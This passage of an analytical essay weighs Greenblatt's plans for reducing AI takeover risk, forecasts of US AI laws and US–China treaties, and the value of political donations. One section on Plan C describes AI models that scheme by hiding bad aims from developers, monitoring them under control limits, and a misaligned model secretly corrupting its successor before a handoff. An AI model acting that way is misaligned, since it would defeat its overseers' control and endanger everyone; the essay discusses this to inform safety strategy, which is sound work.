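Greenblatt concludes from his estimates of each plan's probability and risk that people should mainly work on making Plans C and D go better, although Plan A is by far the safest. Work that helps under only one plan reduces the overall risk by the probability of that plan multiplied by the reduction in risk under it. The risk under Plan A is only 7%, so if Plan A were 5% likely, a project that eliminated that risk entirely would reduce the overall risk by 0.35 percentage points.

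Suppose, again for illustration, that Plan D is 40% likely. A project that cut the risk under Plan D by 5 points would lower the overall risk by 2 points, nearly six times as much as perfecting Plan A. This is a reason to improve technical work in careless companies, but it is not a reason against trying to get Plan A, since shifting 3 percentage points of probability from Plan E to Plan A would also reduce the overall risk by about 2 points (3% × 68).

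| Change, using the illustrative probabilities | Fall in overall risk |
|---|---|
| Remove all takeover risk under Plan A | 0.35 points |
| Cut the risk under Plan D by 5 points | 2 points |
| Move 3 points of probability from Plan E to Plan A | 2 points |
| Move 10 points of probability from Plan D to Plan C, if Plan C is 20 points safer | 2 points |

Changing a company's policy might be easier than bringing about a treaty between rival powers, but a campaigner choosing between them would need to know how much easier. The 3-point shift to Plan A and the 10-point shift to Plan C are worth the same, so campaigning for Plan A is the better choice if moving a point of probability to Plan A takes less than about three times as much effort as moving one to Plan C.

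Greenblatt emphasises the staff and leaders of AI companies, who can affect both quantities. They can do better safety research with whatever resources they have and persuade the company to use its lead for safety, which would move the world from Plan D to Plan C. Greenblatt wants people at these companies because he thinks the existing work is not enough, whereas Garriga-Alonso thought alignment researchers at Anthropic should stay because he believed it was.

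### Spending a lead of a few months

Greenblatt and a co-author give a much more detailed version of Plan C in their rough draft of the alignment roadmap for *AI 2040*. They assume that the leading company is willing to make large sacrifices to reduce the risk of takeover, including a delay of several months, and that its competitors are one to twelve months behind, compared with two to nine months in the 2025 post.

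The company first prepares, until AI makes its research staff about three times as productive. After that, models may be capable of scheming, which means pursuing bad aims while hiding them from their developers. They are also useful enough to greatly speed up safety research. The company therefore has the models do this research under close monitoring, with limits that should hold even if the models are misaligned.

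The company pauses once its models are capable enough that they could run AI development and safety research themselves if they were aligned. An earlier pause would use up the lead while the models were less helpful, and a later one would mean working with models that are harder to control. The company uses most of the lead to make these models trustworthy and good at safety work, then hands over to them. It saves the rest because the AIs will also need time to align their successors.

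Monitoring a model is easier to test than aligning it, because the company can have one team play a misaligned AI and see whether another team catches it. To work on scheming, researchers might have to study models they have deliberately made deceptive and hope the results carry over to real schemers. Greenblatt and his co-author worry most that a misaligned model will secretly make the next one misaligned too. If nobody notices, the handoff gives control to the misaligned system that the pause was supposed to fix.

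Some of the AI labour would go into gaining more time. For example, AI might help to invent ways for the United States and China to check that they are both keeping an agreement, or demonstrate dangers that convince governments to act. Part of the work under Plan C would therefore make Plans A and B more likely, so the two kinds of work in the table above partly overlap.

Greenblatt and his co-author write that even if a company carries out Plan C well, takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome, and they expect companies to do something much less reasonable in practice. This is hard to reconcile with an overall risk of 35%. If "most likely" means at least 50%, and Plans D and E are no safer than Plan C, then Plans A and B would need a combined probability of at least 35% to bring the overall risk down that far, even if Plan B were as safe as Plan A.

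The discrepancy may exist because Greenblatt became more pessimistic, because his co-author was more pessimistic to begin with, or because takeover could be the most likely of many outcomes but still have a probability below 50%. The roadmap also allows for a lead of only one month, which would make its Plan C more dangerous than the version in the 2025 post.

### Shorter timelines and a fuller Plan A

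Greenblatt has revised his timelines more clearly than his estimates of takeover risk. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE means software engineering), he raised his probability that AI will fully automate AI research and development by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%, though he called these guesses unstable. If the new estimate is right, governments have less time to arrange Plan A or Plan B before companies reach the stage when the extra years would help most. The overall risk could therefore rise even if his estimate for each plan stayed the same.

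His record gives some reason to take the new dates seriously. He came second out of 413 entries in a 2025 AI forecasting contest, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. But as with superforecasters, accuracy over a year is weak evidence about the chance of takeover under a hypothetical treaty.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario for Plan A in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the two countries agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, in which AI rapidly improves AI, and each verifies that the other complies. The following decade is meant for solving alignment.

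The scenario's ten years match Greenblatt's Plan A, but the scenario isn't evidence that Plan A has become more likely. The AI Futures Project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, though plausible enough to aim for, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls it a wish list. Reading the 7% as a forecast for the actual world assumes that governments will do what the scenario recommends.

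### Objections to racing for a lead

Several writers criticized strategies like Plan C in November 2026, though none of them was responding to Greenblatt's estimates. One problem is that the lead may be too short. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, infers from Anthropic's behaviour that it intends to race to the most capable AI it can control, pause to use its lead for alignment work, and then gamble on a drastic action to secure the future. CA23 expects its lead to be less than a month when it pauses. That is below even the roadmap's minimum, so a company with excellent intentions could end up with little more time than the team in Plan D.

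CA23 grants that this is one of very few fully worked-out plans and that it might be the best one if the risk of misalignment were negligible. But Plan C exists because the risk is not negligible, so Greenblatt cannot use that defence.

Others object that racing makes the safer plans less likely. The blogger Scott Alexander defended a version of Plan C in which responsible companies go as fast as they can, then use their lead to make the AI safer and release it just before a less careful competitor would overtake them. Buterin replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is no different from openly trying to dominate everyone else. He argued that both plans rest on the belief that "we are the good guys" and must therefore get there first, though he had only medium confidence in his argument.

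Supporters of SURA ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness") want people who think their company is building something that could end the world to resign and explain their fears to the press and governments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, sides with them and thinks anyone who keeps building such a thing needs a very good reason. He adds that Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause and objects mainly to people who campaign only for resignations, so the practical disagreement is smaller than it looks.

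Greenblatt and his co-author considered a similar step for a whole company, which they call "self immolation". The leading company would stop making its models more capable, put everything into safety and let its competitors pass it. It could then offer them its safety methods, and its sacrifice would show governments that the danger was real. Greenblatt and his co-author think chief executives would almost certainly refuse, and that competitors might not use the methods properly. They also find it quite plausible that stopping will look obviously right in hindsight.

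Greenblatt's conditional estimates can help show how much damage racing would have to do to outweigh its benefits. Suppose Plan C is 25% likely and a company can reduce the risk of takeover under it by 10 points by racing, which lowers the overall risk by 2.5 points. If the race also makes governments less willing to cooperate, and this moves 4 points of probability from Plan A to Plan E, the overall risk rises by 2.7 points. On balance, the company has then made takeover slightly more likely.

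## Whether comparable estimates exist for AI governance

Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover at 7% with strong international cooperation and 75% with almost no effort, so anyone who accepts his figures will want to know how likely governments are to act. Nobody seems to have published a probability that AI governance as a whole will succeed. Forecasters and donors have estimated narrower things: the chance that governments adopt a particular measure, the risk that the measure would remove, and how much extra campaigning would raise the chance of adoption. The value of campaigning for one measure is roughly

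risk removed = increase in the chance of adoption × fall in risk if governments adopt the measure

Most published forecasts give the chance of adoption, which doesn't appear in this formula. A treaty with a 5% chance could be a better cause than one with a 50% chance if campaigners can do more to help it.

### Forecasts of US legislation

Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* covers laws and orders made during 2026. Manifold has a copy of the question under the same title, with a summary of its rules. The question resolves "yes" only if a law or order places at least one new requirement on private companies that develop or deploy AI. The requirement must be meant to prevent material harm from a model's general capabilities or misuse, and it must apply because of how capable the model is in general. Compulsory safety testing of the most powerful models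 would count, but a rule about chatbots for children would not.

Two betting sites have looser rules. Polymarket's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?* covers any federal law that bans some AI system, limits how developers train AI, stops people using it for certain purposes or requires human oversight. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* includes a similar market from Kalshi, a US exchange, on laws about language models. Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) includes a longer-range forecast for compulsory safety checks on AI models by January 2029.

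| Platform | Deadline | Date of forecast | Chance | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, safety checks | 20 January 2029 | August 2025 | 35% | – |
| Kalshi | 1 January 2027 | March 2026 | 32% | – |
| Polymarket | End of 2026 | Mid-May 2026 | 30% | $98,000 traded |
| Manifold | End of 2026 | May 2026 | 26% | 34 traders |
| Metaculus, statute or order | End of 2026 | July 2026 | 21% | 820 forecasters |

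Polymarket's price had dropped to 13% by the end of May, according to Value the Markets' *Understanding the Low Odds of a Federal AI Safety Bill by 2027*. Only $98,000 was traded in the market's first six months, so a few large bets could have caused much of the drop.

In May, a trader on Manifold noted that the price had risen by 12 points on news that the White House was studying an order to vet new AI models before release. President Trump signed an order on 2 June, but Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models. The market resolves to "yes" only if there is a requirement, so traders who had correctly predicted an executive order on vetting could still lose their bets.

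All these forecasts predate the autumn's main developments. On 29 September, AI companies signed voluntary commitments at the White House, and Reuters reported in December that six of them had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. According to Transformer's article *The strongest AI bills yet*, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI as of 4 December, and none had become law. Without a last-minute law or order, the questions about 2026 should resolve "no".

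That would not prove the 21% wrong, because events with a 21% chance usually don't happen. The previous year's result doesn't prove that year's forecast wrong either. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* had a final forecast of 1% for a law by the end of 2025, and Congress passed none that qualified. To qualify, a law needed binding provisions that specifically target AI. Executive orders, research funding and study committees didn't count. Congress did pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act in 2025, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, but RAND treated it as a law about content. In August 2026, it was still the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

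A law can also pass and make things worse. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for the safety of the most advanced AI, but "net-negative as written" because it would override so many state laws. If Congress had passed that version, an adoption question could have resolved "yes" on a law that Bullock thought harmful. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as part of the same framework. That act has since changed, and Transformer reports that the revised version leaves stronger state laws in place but sets no binding federal safety standards.

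### Treaties and pauses

Forecasts of international agreements come from far fewer people. Metaculus has two nearly identical questions about a treaty that controls or monitors AI development. *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* requires only that the United States and China sign the treaty, while *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) requires both to be parties to it, which for the United States normally means the Senate has approved it.

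Manifold has stricter questions. *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* requires a binding halt or limit on the most advanced systems, with real enforcement such as inspections, chip controls or sanctions. Either the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom must all adopt it, or some of them must adopt it and commit to enforcing it against everyone else. An entry in *AI Singularity Props* covers a US–China agreement to restrict frontier research because of extinction risk. Another question, listed beside *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, covers an international pause on such runs.

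| Event | Deadline | Date of forecast | Chance | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China sign a treaty | 2030 / 2035 | January 2025 | 35% / 59% | 19 |
| US and China are parties to a treaty | 2030 / 2035 | July 2025 | 19% / 30% | – |
| Same | 2030 / 2035 | October 2025 | 16% / 25% | 22 |
| Enforced moratorium | End of 2033 | March 2026 | 23% | 9 |
| US–China agreement to restrict frontier research | End of 2026 | March 2026 | 6% | 10 |
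| International pause on large training runs in effect | 1 January 2028 | January 2025 | 5% | – |

Signing should be more likely than becoming a party, because presidents sometimes sign treaties that the Senate never approves. The forecasts for signing are nearly twice as high, but they were made six months earlier by only 19 people, so it's hard to say how much of the gap is due to the extra legal step.

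Manifold's moratorium forecast is probably too high, or Metaculus' treaty forecast too low. Linear interpolation between Metaculus' October figures gives about a 23% chance that, by the end of 2033, the United States and China will both belong to a treaty that at least monitors AI. Manifold's traders gave the same chance to an enforced halt, a much stronger measure. The moratorium could happen without China, which makes it somewhat more likely, but with only nine traders, the match is best treated as a coincidence.

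Weaker measures get higher forecasts. Metaculus gave a 40% chance that at least three G7 countries would take part in a new international organisation for AI safety before 2029, though such an organisation might have no power to stop anything.

A treaty also has to come in time. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028. If they are right, much of the probability in the treaty forecasts falls after the years when a treaty would help most.

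In *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 15% chance that talks between the United States and China would end in a well-designed pause that satisfied both countries and most of the AI safety community. He assumes that the United States has decided it wants a pause and has approached China. China is behind in the race, so delay would suit it, but he has heard from specialists in Washington that it is a notoriously difficult negotiating partner. He also expects the Trump administration to botch the talks.

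Alexander's 15% assumes that the United States seeks such talks, which is the hardest political step. If the chance of that were 20%, the chance of a pause by this route would be only 3%. But multiplying his 15% by a realistic chance of US interest could give too low an answer. He imagines the administration's attitude changing "magically", without the frightening accidents that might actually change it, and after such accidents China would probably be more willing to agree too.

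Companies can pause without a treaty. On a question listed beside Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023), 133 forecasters gave a 0.1% chance that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce a safety pause on all training runs above a certain size before 2026. A much smaller pause would count in Kalshi's market, shown in Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons*. That market covered a pause for safety in any AI research, training or development by one of four companies before 2027, and it stood at 13% in June 2026.

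OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning in August, Axios reported. In November, the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* described another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in training and evaluating its most capable models. Either pause should be enough for a "yes" on a plain reading of Kalshi's rules. In June, traders had thought such a pause unlikely. But the September pause lasted less than two weeks and applied only to OpenAI, so it is very different from the ten years of international restraint in Greenblatt's Plan A.

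### Recognising a law and recognising success

Adoption questions are fairly easy to settle because governments keep records. Manifold's *Will 1 or more countries ratify the TAISC AI Treaty* resolves according to the treaty's own register of countries that have agreed to be bound by it. A country that signs but doesn't ratify by the deadline doesn't count. One trader still asked whether a different treaty with equal or stricter terms would count, but amending the rules can easily remove that kind of doubt.

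Like "alignment is solved", "governance succeeds" is hard to judge. If governments sign a treaty and no catastrophe follows, the treaty may have prevented one, or alignment may have been easy all along. If a catastrophe does happen, the treaty may still have delayed it by ten years. Judges would have to agree on what would have happened without the treaty, and no official record contains that.

Metaculus ran into this difficulty in its AI Pathways workshop with the Future of Life Institute, where subject experts and professional forecasters worked through four scenarios for 2030. They gave "meaningful" US policy action a low chance before 2027, but a higher one if an AI incident happened first. They defined meaningful action as policy that reduces existential risk by more than a trivial amount. This is a better definition than one that counts any law mentioning AI, but two people could still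 disagree about whether the same law meets it.

### How much a measure would reduce the risk

The 2023 collaboration between sceptical and concerned forecasters is one of the few sources of estimates of how a governance measure would change the risk of an AI catastrophe. The median concerned participant put that risk at no less than 20%, and an enforced international pause would have lowered the estimate to 9%. Compulsory testing, which resembles the measure in many of the US adoption questions, would not have changed it.

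This doesn't show that testing is useless, because the median concerned participant already gave the requirement an 80% chance, so their estimate of catastrophe already included most of its effect. If testing removed 5 percentage points of risk, someone 80% sure it would be required should lower their estimate by only 1 point when it was. The group gave a pause only a 5% chance, so a pause would be a much bigger surprise. It would also be evidence that governments were taking the danger seriously in other ways, which may explain some of the fall to 9%.

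The Forecasting Research Institute studied a narrower risk in more detail in 2025. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, researchers recruited 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. According to the institute's memo of the same title, participants estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then how various language model capabilities and safeguards would change that chance.

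The median expert gave such an epidemic a 0.3% chance per year, or 1.5% if language models had several new capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Safeguards that only stopped language models from helping could remove at most this 1.2-point increase. Removing all of it would cut the risk by 80% and prevent at least 1,200 expected deaths a year (1.2% of 100,000). Other measures, such as stricter checks on orders for synthetic DNA, could also reduce the original 0.3%.

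This design suits governance better than most questions about whether a policy will be adopted, because it holds the harm fixed and varies the policy. But the result can't be converted into an estimate of the risk of AI takeover, because an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is far from an existential catastrophe and misuse of AI by people is a different problem from misalignment.

Experiments can also test part of the forecast. The company Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether access to language models helped 153 novices with laboratory work. Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026 that access made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of an outbreak in 2028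 after seeing the results, and their estimates moved closer together. They expected the chance of an outbreak to be twice as high if a future trial found a fivefold improvement. The sceptical and concerned forecasters of AI extinction had no such trial, and their estimates hardly changed after two months of argument.

### What specialists have said

In 2023, Räuker and Aird tried to find out which policies specialists would pursue. Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* describes the project, which Open Philanthropy commissioned. They sent the survey to 229 people whom Rethink Priorities believed to know about AI governance from a long-term perspective. Rethink Priorities defined an intermediate goal as one more specific than "reduce existential risk from AI accidents" but less specific than a particular project.

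The survey was meant to help people judge how much effort each goal deserved. Open Philanthropy had good reason to want this, since its staff struggled to tell which goals would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome. But Rethink Priorities shared the results only with people who requested them and agreed to its rules on passing them on, so they never became public estimates that others could check or build on. They would also be out of date, because the respondents answered before most of the laws and proposals described above existed.

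One critic of this approach thought researchers should identify valuable goals by starting from the outcome they need and reasoning backwards to what would have to happen first. He thought a survey was the wrong way to do this.

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares four paths the world could take: an international system able to halt dangerous AI development, a US national project to build advanced AI first, light regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's projects. They favour the first, which they call "Off Switch and Halt", and set out what would have to be true for each path to end well. They rank the paths by argument rather than by multiplying probabilities.

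One reader summarised the case for the halt as depending on the fewest conditions, but added that the chance of all a plan's conditions holding matters more. A plan with one condition that has a 10% chance of holding is less likely to succeed than a plan with three independent conditions that each have a 50% chance, since all three would hold 12.5% of the time. If the single condition is that the major powers agree to a halt, the forecasts above suggest that 10% is not an unreasonable illustration. Barnett and Scher could accept that figure and still be right if the conditions for surviving the other paths are even less likely to hold. Their argument depends on this comparison, but readers have to supply the numbers.

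### The price of a seat in Congress

The most complete calculation of what extra political effort achieves is for one candidate, Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. The act requires large AI developers to follow safety plans and report incidents. Bores announced in October 2025 that he was running for Congress, and Eric Neyman's *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* (2025) estimated the value of a donation.

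Neyman began with a 1.6% chance that Bores would lose the Democratic primary by fewer than 1,000 votes. At about $300 per extra vote, 1,000 more votes would cost $300,000, or about $190,000 for each percentage point added to Bores's chance of winning. Neyman thought that money given on the first day was worth two and a half times as much because it would attract endorsements, which lowered the cost per point to about $75,000. He then allowed for the chance that more donations would provoke more spending by Bores's opponents, which raised it to $85,000.

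His estimate of what a victory would achieve has four steps:

| Step | Neyman's estimate |
|---|---|
| Difference in existential risk between generally wise and unwise US government decisions on AI | 5 percentage points |
| Congress's share of the government's influence | 10% |
| Improvement in Congress's record on AI with Bores as a member | 2% |
| Adjustment for his influence outside Congress, for instance as a cabinet secretary | × 2 |
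| Fall in existential risk if he wins | 0.02 points, or 1 in 5,000 |

At a constant $85,000 per point, raising the chance of victory by 100 points would cost $8.5 million, or $4.25 million for each 0.01-point reduction in risk. A commenter on *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* got a similar figure and compared it with $100 million, a price they had seen for a "good bet".

Neyman's estimate is about 2.4 percentage points per billion dollars, in the units used earlier for alignment research, where the highest comparable figure was 0.7. But his rate applies only to the next few donations, since nobody could usefully spend a billion dollars on one primary. An individual could legally give up to $7,000, half of it for the general election.

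In *Epistemic spot check*, Dickens rebuilt the first half of the calculation and thought its structure was very reasonable. He replaced most of the single numbers with ranges. Neyman had been 50% confident that the cost per percentage point lay between $40,000 and $170,000, while Dickens's range was $36,000 to $380,000. Most of the uncertainty came from the cost of a vote. He called two other inputs, the bonus for early money and the discount for provoking opponents, "completely made up", though he didn't think they could be wrong by as much.

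As Dickens pointed out, this half covers only the cost of changing an election. A full model would also have to show how a representative affects legislation and how that legislation reduces risk. Neyman's four steps are a rough attempt at this, based on his own judgement. If the government's choices mattered as much as the 68-point gap between Greenblatt's Plans A and E, the donation would be worth nearly 14 times as much.

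The first half also changed quickly. By April 2026, Neyman had raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning from 20% to 30%. In *Update on the Alex Bores campaign*, he estimated that another $3,500 would increase that chance by a little over 0.01 percentage points, or just under $350,000 per point, about four times the October cost. The deadline for impressing potential endorsers had passed, and both the campaign and outside groups had more money than he had expected, so each extra dollar won fewer votes.

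Neyman had originally guessed that a technology-industry group would spend about $2 million if donations to Bores drew it into the race. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported that a group funded by investors in OpenAI had spent more than $7 million against Bores, while groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, whose victory CBS News projected on 23 June (*Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*, 2026).

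A candidate with a 30% chance usually loses, so Bores's defeat is weak evidence about the quality of Neyman's forecast. It matters more for judging the value of this kind of donation. Neyman believed that the group opposing Bores mainly wanted to frighten other politicians, and that it could claim credit for a defeat even if its advertisements had helped Bores by attracting press coverage. If other legislators now avoid AI safety, the campaign may have made some laws less likely. Neyman's discount for provoking opponents only slightly accounted for this. His 1-in-5,000 figure measures what a win would achieve and leaves out the possible harm from a prominent loss.

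A model of a campaign for an international pause would also need to estimate both how much the campaign changes the chance of a pause and how much a pause reduces risk. For the concerned group in the collaboration, the pause was associated with a fall in risk of at least 11 percentage points. If the pause caused all of that fall, each percentage point added to its chance would reduce risk by 0.11 points. Campaigners would have to add each point for about $47 million to match Neyman's October price, but could spend up to $1.1 billion per point and still meet the commenter's $100 million standard. There is no estimate of how much a campaign changes the chance of a pause. Neyman's usual methods don't help because past elections provide evidence about the cost of a vote, but there have been no past AI treaties.

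### What a missing number means

A forecast of a 16% chance that a treaty will be adopted already accounts for the campaigning that forecasters expect. The chance could be low because few people are working on the treaty or because their work achieves nothing, so the forecast alone can't show whether advocacy is hopeless.

The lack of a published figure for the effect of advocacy is even weaker evidence. Neyman said he could write little about other political opportunities because most of them are sensitive, and Räuker and Aird restricted access to their results. Campaigners have reasons to keep estimates private that alignment researchers mostly don't have, since publishing a price for influencing a legislator would help opponents and embarrass the legislator. The commenter who worked out Neyman's price also said that public calculations as thorough as Neyman's are "vanishingly rare" for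 existential risk in general. Alignment has more figures partly because career advisers and model builders guessed the numbers they needed as inputs.

Attendees of the 2026 summit ranked policy work far above technical research when asked what most needed more resources, so people who know the field don't seem to regard governance as hopeless. Their ranking could be mistaken, but it makes it unlikely that the estimate is missing because informed people calculated it and got zero.

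The results of past campaigns would be better evidence. After California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, Bores made AI safety his priority and got the RAISE Act through New York's legislature despite heavy lobbying against it. New York's governor signed an amended version in December 2025, and Value the Markets reports that Illinois passed its own bill in May 2026. These cases suggest that a determined legislator can sometimes change state law even when a well-funded industry objects. They are much weaker evidence about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China, and none has yet led to an estimate of how much the new laws reduce the risk.
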